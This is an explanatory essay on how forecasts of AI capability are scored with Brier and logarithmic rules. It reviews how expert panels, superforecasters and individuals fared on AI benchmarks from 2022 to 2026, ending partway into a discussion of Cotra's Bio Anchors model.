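# How forecasts of AI capability are judged, and why some misses are forgiven

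## What an AI capability forecast is and how its accuracy is scored

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given time, or of when they will be able to do a given thing. AI researchers make these forecasts in surveys, company heads in interviews, and members of the public on forecasting websites. Much of the attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ, but AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The predicted dates have moved much earlier in a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. On Metaculus, a public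 forecasting website, the crowd's median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

When answers change that much, the old ones, the new ones or both will turn out to be badly wrong, and people already disagree about how much such errors should count against forecasters. Some see a changed date as a reason to stop listening, while others think an honest forecaster changes the date when the evidence changes. Forecasters of tornadoes, earthquakes and epidemics face the same argument, and most of the tools for settling it come from meteorology.

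### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast is a probability for a yes-or-no question with a deadline. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, put 30% on machines reaching parity with human intelligence by 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A forecaster can instead give a median date, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, such as the survey's 2047. A range also shows how unsure the forecaster is. In 2021 Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

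A scenario is a forecast in story form. AI 2027 is one, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote it because they knew of no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. Detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true in full. A story with twenty independent steps, each 90% likely, has about a 12% chance of doing so. A reader who marks a scenario wrong at its first departure from events is applying a test that its authors probably expected it to fail.

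A conditional forecast predicts only what will happen if a stated condition holds. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even modest early automation speeds up progress substantially if AI eventually automates most of the mental work in research and development. If the condition never holds, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Sarma and colleagues still want more forecasts of this kind, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns very little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

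### Scoring a probability

The standard score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, into reporting whatever would score well in place of what they thought. His remedy was to take the gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$ (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), square it, and average over all $n$ forecasts. In its modern form the Brier score is

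$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and anybody can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. The other common score, the logarithmic score, depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability $p$, the penalty is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not, also averaged over the questions.

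Both scores have the property that Brier wanted, and for his own score it takes one line to show. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance is $q$ but announces $p$. The penalty she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot reduce $q(1-q)$, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only if the probability she announces, $p$, equals the one she believes, $q$. With the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero also gives $p=q$. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a rule strictly proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by announcing what she believes. Many sensible-looking rules lack this property. For example, if the penalty is the absolute gap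 between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believes 70% does better to announce 100%, because her expected penalty falls from 0.42 to 0.30.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize misplaced certainty. The worst possible Brier score on a single question is 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who was certain and wrong, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They also note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. For dates, statisticians can apply Brier's rule to the statement "it will have happened by $x$" for every possible $x$ and add up the results. This requires the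 forecaster's probability for every date, and a published median gives only one of them.

Suppose a forecaster answers 70% to each of ten questions, and seven of the events happen. She is off by 0.3 seven times and by 0.7 three times, so her Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

| Answer to all ten questions | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Misses an onlooker counts |
|---|---|---|---|
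| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | none (no side taken) |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 3 |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and seven happen. Her calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, is perfect. But a count of right and wrong calls gives her three misses, the same as someone who was certain all ten would happen. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a count registers only which side of a threshold a probability falls on, so 51% and 100% are scored the same. If all ten events had happened, she would have had no misses but worse calibration.

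Good calibration alone is a modest achievement, though. Brier's paper contains ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. That is 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs up to 2 because it counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately. The actual forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, less than half as much, by distinguishing the wet occasions from the dry ones.

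### Warnings and events

Public warnings are cruder than probabilities because an authority either issues one or doesn't. Meteorologists sort the results into a two-by-two table. The numbers below describe a made-up year of daily rain forecasts and come from *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide to checking forecasts from a World Meteorological Organization group.

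| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | hit (82) | false alarm (38) |
| **No warning** | unwarned event (23) | correct silence (222) |

The forecasts predicted rain on 78% of the days when it rained, and 32% of the rain forecasts were false alarms. Overall, 83% of the forecasts were right, but a forecaster who never predicted rain would have been right on 71% of days. The rarer an event is, the more accurate a forecaster can be by this measure without ever predicting it.

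An authority that warns at a lower probability will miss fewer events and raise more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The WMO guide says deliberate overwarning may be justified for fog at airports, because an unwarned event is so expensive. Someone who warns of a 10% chance of disaster expects no disaster nine times out of ten, but the table still counts those nine warnings as false alarms.

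Meteorologists use the word "miss" only for an event that happened without a warning. In arguments about AI, a miss is any forecast that turned out wrong, whether it underestimated or overestimated progress. A warning with no deadline is comfortable for the forecaster because it can never become a false alarm, but that also makes it useless to anyone who wants to check it.

### The most likely year and the median year

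The mode of a forecast is the most likely date. It can be years earlier than the median when the distribution has a long right tail. Forecasts of AI milestones are likely to have this shape, because the event cannot arrive earlier than today but might take many decades. Here is an invented forecast, dated the end of 2026, for some AI capability.

| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | Later or never |
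|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in that year | 10% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 35% |
| Chance of arrival by year's end | 10% | 25% | 37% | 46% | 53% | 58% | 62% | 65% | |

The most likely year for the event is 2028, and the median is 2031. A headline giving 2028 would be correct about the mode, but this forecaster sees a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

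Suppose 2028 ends without the capability arriving, and nobody has learned anything else in the meantime. The remaining years hold 75 percentage points of the original probability, and half of that is reached in 2034. The median has therefore moved three years later, from 2031 to 2034, although the forecaster has not reconsidered anything. A reader who saw the most likely year, 2028, in one article and the new median, 2034, in the next will conclude that the forecast has moved by six years. The AI Futures Project complained about part of this problem in January 2026, when newspapers compared its old most likely year with newer figures based on medians.

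### Why one event settles so little

Ten questions provide little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, and one provides almost none. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that on the morning of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, The New York Times 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. She lost, so the four forecasts' Brier scores on that question range from 0.52 to 0.98, all worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. But events given a 72% chance should fail to happen 28 times in 100, so one miss is little evidence against FiveThirtyEight's forecast. The result is more useful for comparing forecasters, because Clinton's defeat was 28 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the consortium's.

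Judging a forecaster's accuracy can take many election cycles. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) estimates how many under assumptions generous to forecasters. Someone who calls 75% of elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, before the record has a 95% chance of beating a coin-flipper's. Separating a forecaster with 89% skill from one with 85% takes 2,588 years. *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* (Berry, 2024) replies that various statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in a reasonable time, and that forecasts that have survived many election cycles are probably informative.

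One might hope to get around the shortage by scoring all the state results. Grimmer and colleagues show why this helps less than it seems to. If a forecaster calls $N$ states in each of $T$ elections, and errors within one election have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT}+\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single call. More states shrink the left-hand term and leave the right-hand one where it was. The same ought to hold for AI. Questions about a dozen AI tests over the same two years all depend on one underlying pace of progress, so a forecasting tournament like that of 2022 contains fewer independent trials than it has questions.

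Forecasts of AGI are harder to assess than forecasts of elections because AGI is a one-time event. It had not occurred when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so nobody had a track record of forecasting it. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions, such as whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named exam by a given year, does not guarantee the same on AGI.

People also disagree about what would count as the predicted event. A yes-or-no forecast needs a resolution, which is a decision on how the question turned out, made under criteria set in advance. In the survey with the 2047 median for machines that outperform humans at every task, the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because the first is forecasting a capability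 and the second its effect on the economy. Metaculus addresses this by writing concrete criteria, but these narrow what is being forecast, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes its dates earlier.

Forecasts have long been vague in this way. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which might have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A carefully defined forecast can still be hard to score. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is fairly clear, but no company is likely to face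 that choice in public.

### Accurate, reasonable, believable

The outcome determines whether a forecast was accurate, but whether it was reasonable depends on what the forecaster could have known at the time. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction* describes a tendency, even among statisticians, to judge both by the outcome. After the 2016 election, Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium said that the state polls had been off in a way not seen in earlier presidential elections. This defends the forecast as reasonable though wrong. The strength of that defense depends on how much room a forecaster should have left for an unprecedented error, and a 99% forecast leaves very little.

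Whether to believe the forecaster next time is a separate question. It depends partly on what caused the old error, what the forecaster did about it, and whether the old forecast was sincere. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose scheme the WMO guide follows, distinguished between how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement and how well it matches events. Someone who honestly said 99% in 2016, found the fault and now leaves wider margins may deserve more belief at the next election than someone who said 55% on a hunch and never checked.

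## Expert panels that expected too little, 2022 to 2026

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an earlier series of FRI posts, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) The participants answered 172 questions and could revise their answers after arguing with one another. FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

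By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
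| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a gold medal a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, which are both very poor and fairly close. Their logarithmic penalties were about 3.77 and 2.45, a much wider gap. The gap between logarithmic penalties depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts had thought a gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

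A single miss on a 2.3% forecast proves little. Four misses in the same direction look worse, but all four depended on the same progress in language models, so they count for less than four independent misses would.

These four events all happened, so a person who answered 99% to every question would beat both groups. Finding out whether the experts were better forecasters or just more bullish requires questions on which the bullish answer was wrong.

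### Where the bullish answer lost

On some of the tournament's climate technology questions, forecasters expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both questions, as they had on AI, but here it made them more wrong.

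Over all 38 questions, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

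Individual participants nonetheless failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes the algorithms' success to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a trend line would have predicted AI benchmarks.

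FRI had hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust by checking whether people who were accurate in the short run tended to give high or low estimates of existential risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the various long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't show that people who think AI might kill everyone forecast better or worse than people who think the danger is negligible. However, accuracy was measured across all 38 questions, only some of which were about AI.

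FRI graded its own tournament frankly enough, with 134 questions still open. The next batch resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Earlier forecasts of benchmarks and milestones

Earlier forecasts had also been too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reported forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks that AI systems far exceeded within a year. In mid-2022 he registered his own forecasts for July 2023 and did better. The results fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Open Philanthropy also examined a Metaculus AI tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, although their errors showed no consistent bias across all the questions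 combined.

Surveys of AI researchers don't consistently lean in one direction either. The research group AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys with medians of 2060 and 2047, first polled researchers in 2016. It got 352 replies to questions about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events about six years later and found it hard to judge the researchers as anything other than "just right".

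### A crowd that expected a lot

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, wrote up the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

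| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
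| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected slightly too much. The conclusion is a bit generous for OSWorld, where Epoch AI called the forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. It later corrected that score to 72.6%, which raises the error from about 6 points to about 13.

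The large benchmark miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI guesses at two causes, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents left. Some respondents discussed how hard the test was without looking at the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers invites scrutiny.

The revenue miss is harder to excuse. The survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date by the end of that year, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The respondents were more bullish on AI than almost anyone, yet they badly underestimated this growth. In the same survey, they overestimated how much the public would worry about technology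 by a factor of three.

The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is about what answering 50% every time would score. Many respondents had doubted, on the weapons question, that a model could give real help to non-experts.

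Epoch AI's write-up is based on medians, so it gives little indication of how confident the typical respondent was. In its comparison, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

### LEAP, and a test with fifteen problems

In the summer of 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that asks the same people new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The rest were economists and research staff at policy think tanks, which matters when reading headlines that "AI experts" underestimated something.

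One question in the fourth set, sent out in late 2025, asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

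A note beneath the post makes the jump look smaller. The section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. The best earlier models had each solved a different one, for a total of three. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already solve. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. Their forecast was still off by about five years, but on a test this small, solving three more problems than expected can produce a large miss.

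Something similar happened with a better measure in the spring of 2026. The research organization METR estimates the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already close to the predictions, with more than seven months left in the year.

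By then the superforecasters had raised their expectations. FRI had asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed. The superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts in 2022, but they now expect it to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

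Their forecast for AGI is also slightly earlier than the experts', 2047 against 2050. AGI here means a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median would fall between 2050 and 2065, because an overall 50% chance corresponds to about a 63% chance in the conditional forecast.

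### Todd's audit

The broadest comparison comes from Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it.

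As a LEAP panelist, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Oddly, the AI Digest's respondents had already given a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, a year before the date of Todd's 32% forecast, and with several months less evidence than he had. Todd says he was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. On this question, at least, the AI Digest's self-selected and mostly junior respondents did far better than LEAP's carefully recruited panel.

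The biggest surprises were in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years, but if it is correct, the median was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

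He offers two explanations for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On a steady exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first rise as only two points of progress will expect too little next time. The first explanation is a problem for anyone who concludes from the 2022 tournament that forecasters should just extrapolate, because in early 2025 there were two trends they could have extrapolated.

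Todd's audit and FRI's remarks about LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's measure share a timing problem. If a panel predicts a score for the end of 2026 and AI beats it in May, the underestimate is visible at once. If AI is behind the forecast, nobody can call the forecast wrong until the year is over. An audit in October will therefore find underestimates more easily than overestimates. The gaps in mathematics are too big to be explained this way, but timing could matter for smaller ones. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

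Todd is also grading his own predictions, and he doesn't compute Brier or logarithmic scores for anyone. Some of the predictions he grades were rough remarks in an article. Of the formal ones, he counts three inside the range he had given and two outside it, and in both cases he had expected much slower progress than occurred. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

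### How people took it

The tournament had considerable authority before any of its questions resolved. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* treated such contests as seemingly trustworthy and asked whether readers should therefore lower their own estimates of the risk of human extinction. But it also raised doubts about incentives, since nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

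The main press reaction to the misses was Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), whose headline continued "They were all wrong." The article itself was much more favorable, calling the work of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) one of the most promising ways to settle disputes about the pace of AI. FRI's post announcing the findings, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, got little response on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers follow AI forecasts closely. FRI's list of posts there shows 41 points and one comment for it, compared with 81 points and 12 comments for the launch of LEAP two months later.

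The press also received the launch warmly. The Economist's article on LEAP, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), said that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing" and presented the panel as a way to get a truer sense of the speed of progress. The article focused on the risk of hype, although FRI had reported just that autumn that its forecasters had expected too little.

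Critics faulted LEAP on other grounds. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, one commenter examined a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. FRI had asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually pick each description, and had reported the answers as probabilities. A panelist would answer 30% whether almost sure or barely sure that 30% of the panel would pick "slow", so the number may not be a probability at all. According to the commenter, FRI agreed to correct a related error in how it had described the results. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post by a former number one on the prediction site Manifold, argues more broadly that forecasting hasn't proved very useful and that donors should stop paying for it.

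The superforecasters' own organization, Good Judgment, sells their predictions and has defended them, though on the separate question of how well AI forecasts. In July 2026 FRI announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared the latest AI systems with answers that superforecasters had given once, in July 2024, working mostly alone, when they normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts. These are decent objections, but the reply doesn't address how badly superforecasters had forecast AI.

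Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's contests, in which professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin", but newer results weaken that argument. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

Superforecasters as a group had been less dismissive of AI on this question than the company's tone suggests. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that when LEAP asked them when AI would beat their ForecastBench score, their median answer was 2028. The experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Many of the superforecasters thought the test's design would let AI win early. Others have publicly changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that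 language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

None of this means that superforecasters lost standing because of the AI misses. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* still described them as "the best in the field". FRI now questions its panel monthly and says it wants to identify the people who were most accurate on AI and see what else they believe. That is a sensible response to a panel whose median is repeatedly too low, but the published misses can't have prompted it, because LEAP's first questions went out in the summer of 2025, before FRI published the tournament results.

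### Whether panels get off lightly

Individuals who expected too much have been judged more harshly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, grades what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of twelve. Four were misses, all by named people who had expected too much too soon. The one success was a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

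Several things may explain why a panel's miss is forgiven more readily than a company head's. No single person is responsible for a median, and some panelists may have been much closer to the truth than a low median suggests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the most bullish quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert said 33%. A forecast given as a probability also allows for the other outcome, which a flat promise doesn't. When a company head's deadline passes and nothing has happened, people write about the failed forecast, but when AI beats a panel's forecast, they write about the AI. A company head also has something to sell, so readers may suspect that the forecast was never sincere. They rarely suspect this of a panel of economists and think-tank staff.

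The evidence that panels are forgiven more readily than individuals is thin: a few articles, some vote counts on a forum and one website that selects for loud predictions, which a panel's median was never likely to be. The comparison also mixes who made the forecast with the direction of the error, because the panels expected too little and the individuals too much. The climate questions are a partial check, since there the panels expected too much, by a factor of more than 30 for carbon capture, yet Vox's headline was about AI. Perhaps panels are forgiven for errors in both directions, or perhaps few people care about forecasts of carbon capture. Nobody seems to have run an experiment to separate the effect of the source from that of the direction, which would mean showing people the same wrong forecast under either a panel's name or one person's, with the error too high for some readers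 and too low for others.

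## Bio Anchors: a published model whose headline date lost support

Most of the individuals whose AI forecasts were judged harshly had expected too much, but Ajeya Cotra seems to have expected too little. She published her workings, so readers can see where her forecast went wrong. In 2020 Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supplies much of the money for AI safety work. Her draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when AI would transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, described it in *Forecasting transformative AI* as the forecast he found most informative on the subject.

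### From the brain to a date

Cotra compared the computation needed to train a transformative system with the computation a company could afford in each future year. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain, which she thought performs roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She allowed a transformative system ten times as much, since the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains. Networks of a given type have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so she could estimate that the system would have about $3\times10^{14}$ parameters. The computation needed to train it is then

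$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the system's FLOP per second of experience, and $P$ is its number of parameters. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples needed to train a system with $P$ parameters, with $K$ and $\alpha$ estimated from theory and from experiments on existing networks. $H$, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the system did well. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be years for running a long project.

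Because $H$ multiplies everything else, a one-year horizon requires about 32 million times as much computation as a one-second horizon. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty, and her median estimates range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP depending on its value.

Three of Cotra's six hypotheses were based on short, medium and long horizons. The other three were based on the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She weighted the six by plausibility and, according to a summary by Epoch AI, kept 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

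Three rates determined what a company could afford. Hadshar (2023) lists them in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double about every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected algorithmic progress (better training methods) to halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

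The probability for any year is the share of Cotra's weighted estimates that a company could afford by then. This was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These are chances that the computation will be affordable, not that somebody will have built the system, but Cotra also gave 2050 as her own median for transformative AI. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the median as 2040 with more aggressive inputs and 2090 with conservative ones.

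In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. The update, published almost four months before the release of ChatGPT, made her earlier aggressive case her central one.

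### The parameter that was off

By 2026 the 2050 date had lost most of its support, although no event had refuted it. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the forecast that year in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He judged it against current opinion, which he put between the late 2020s and the 2040s for people who expect present methods to work. His description of the error as "twenty years too late" is therefore partly a forecast.

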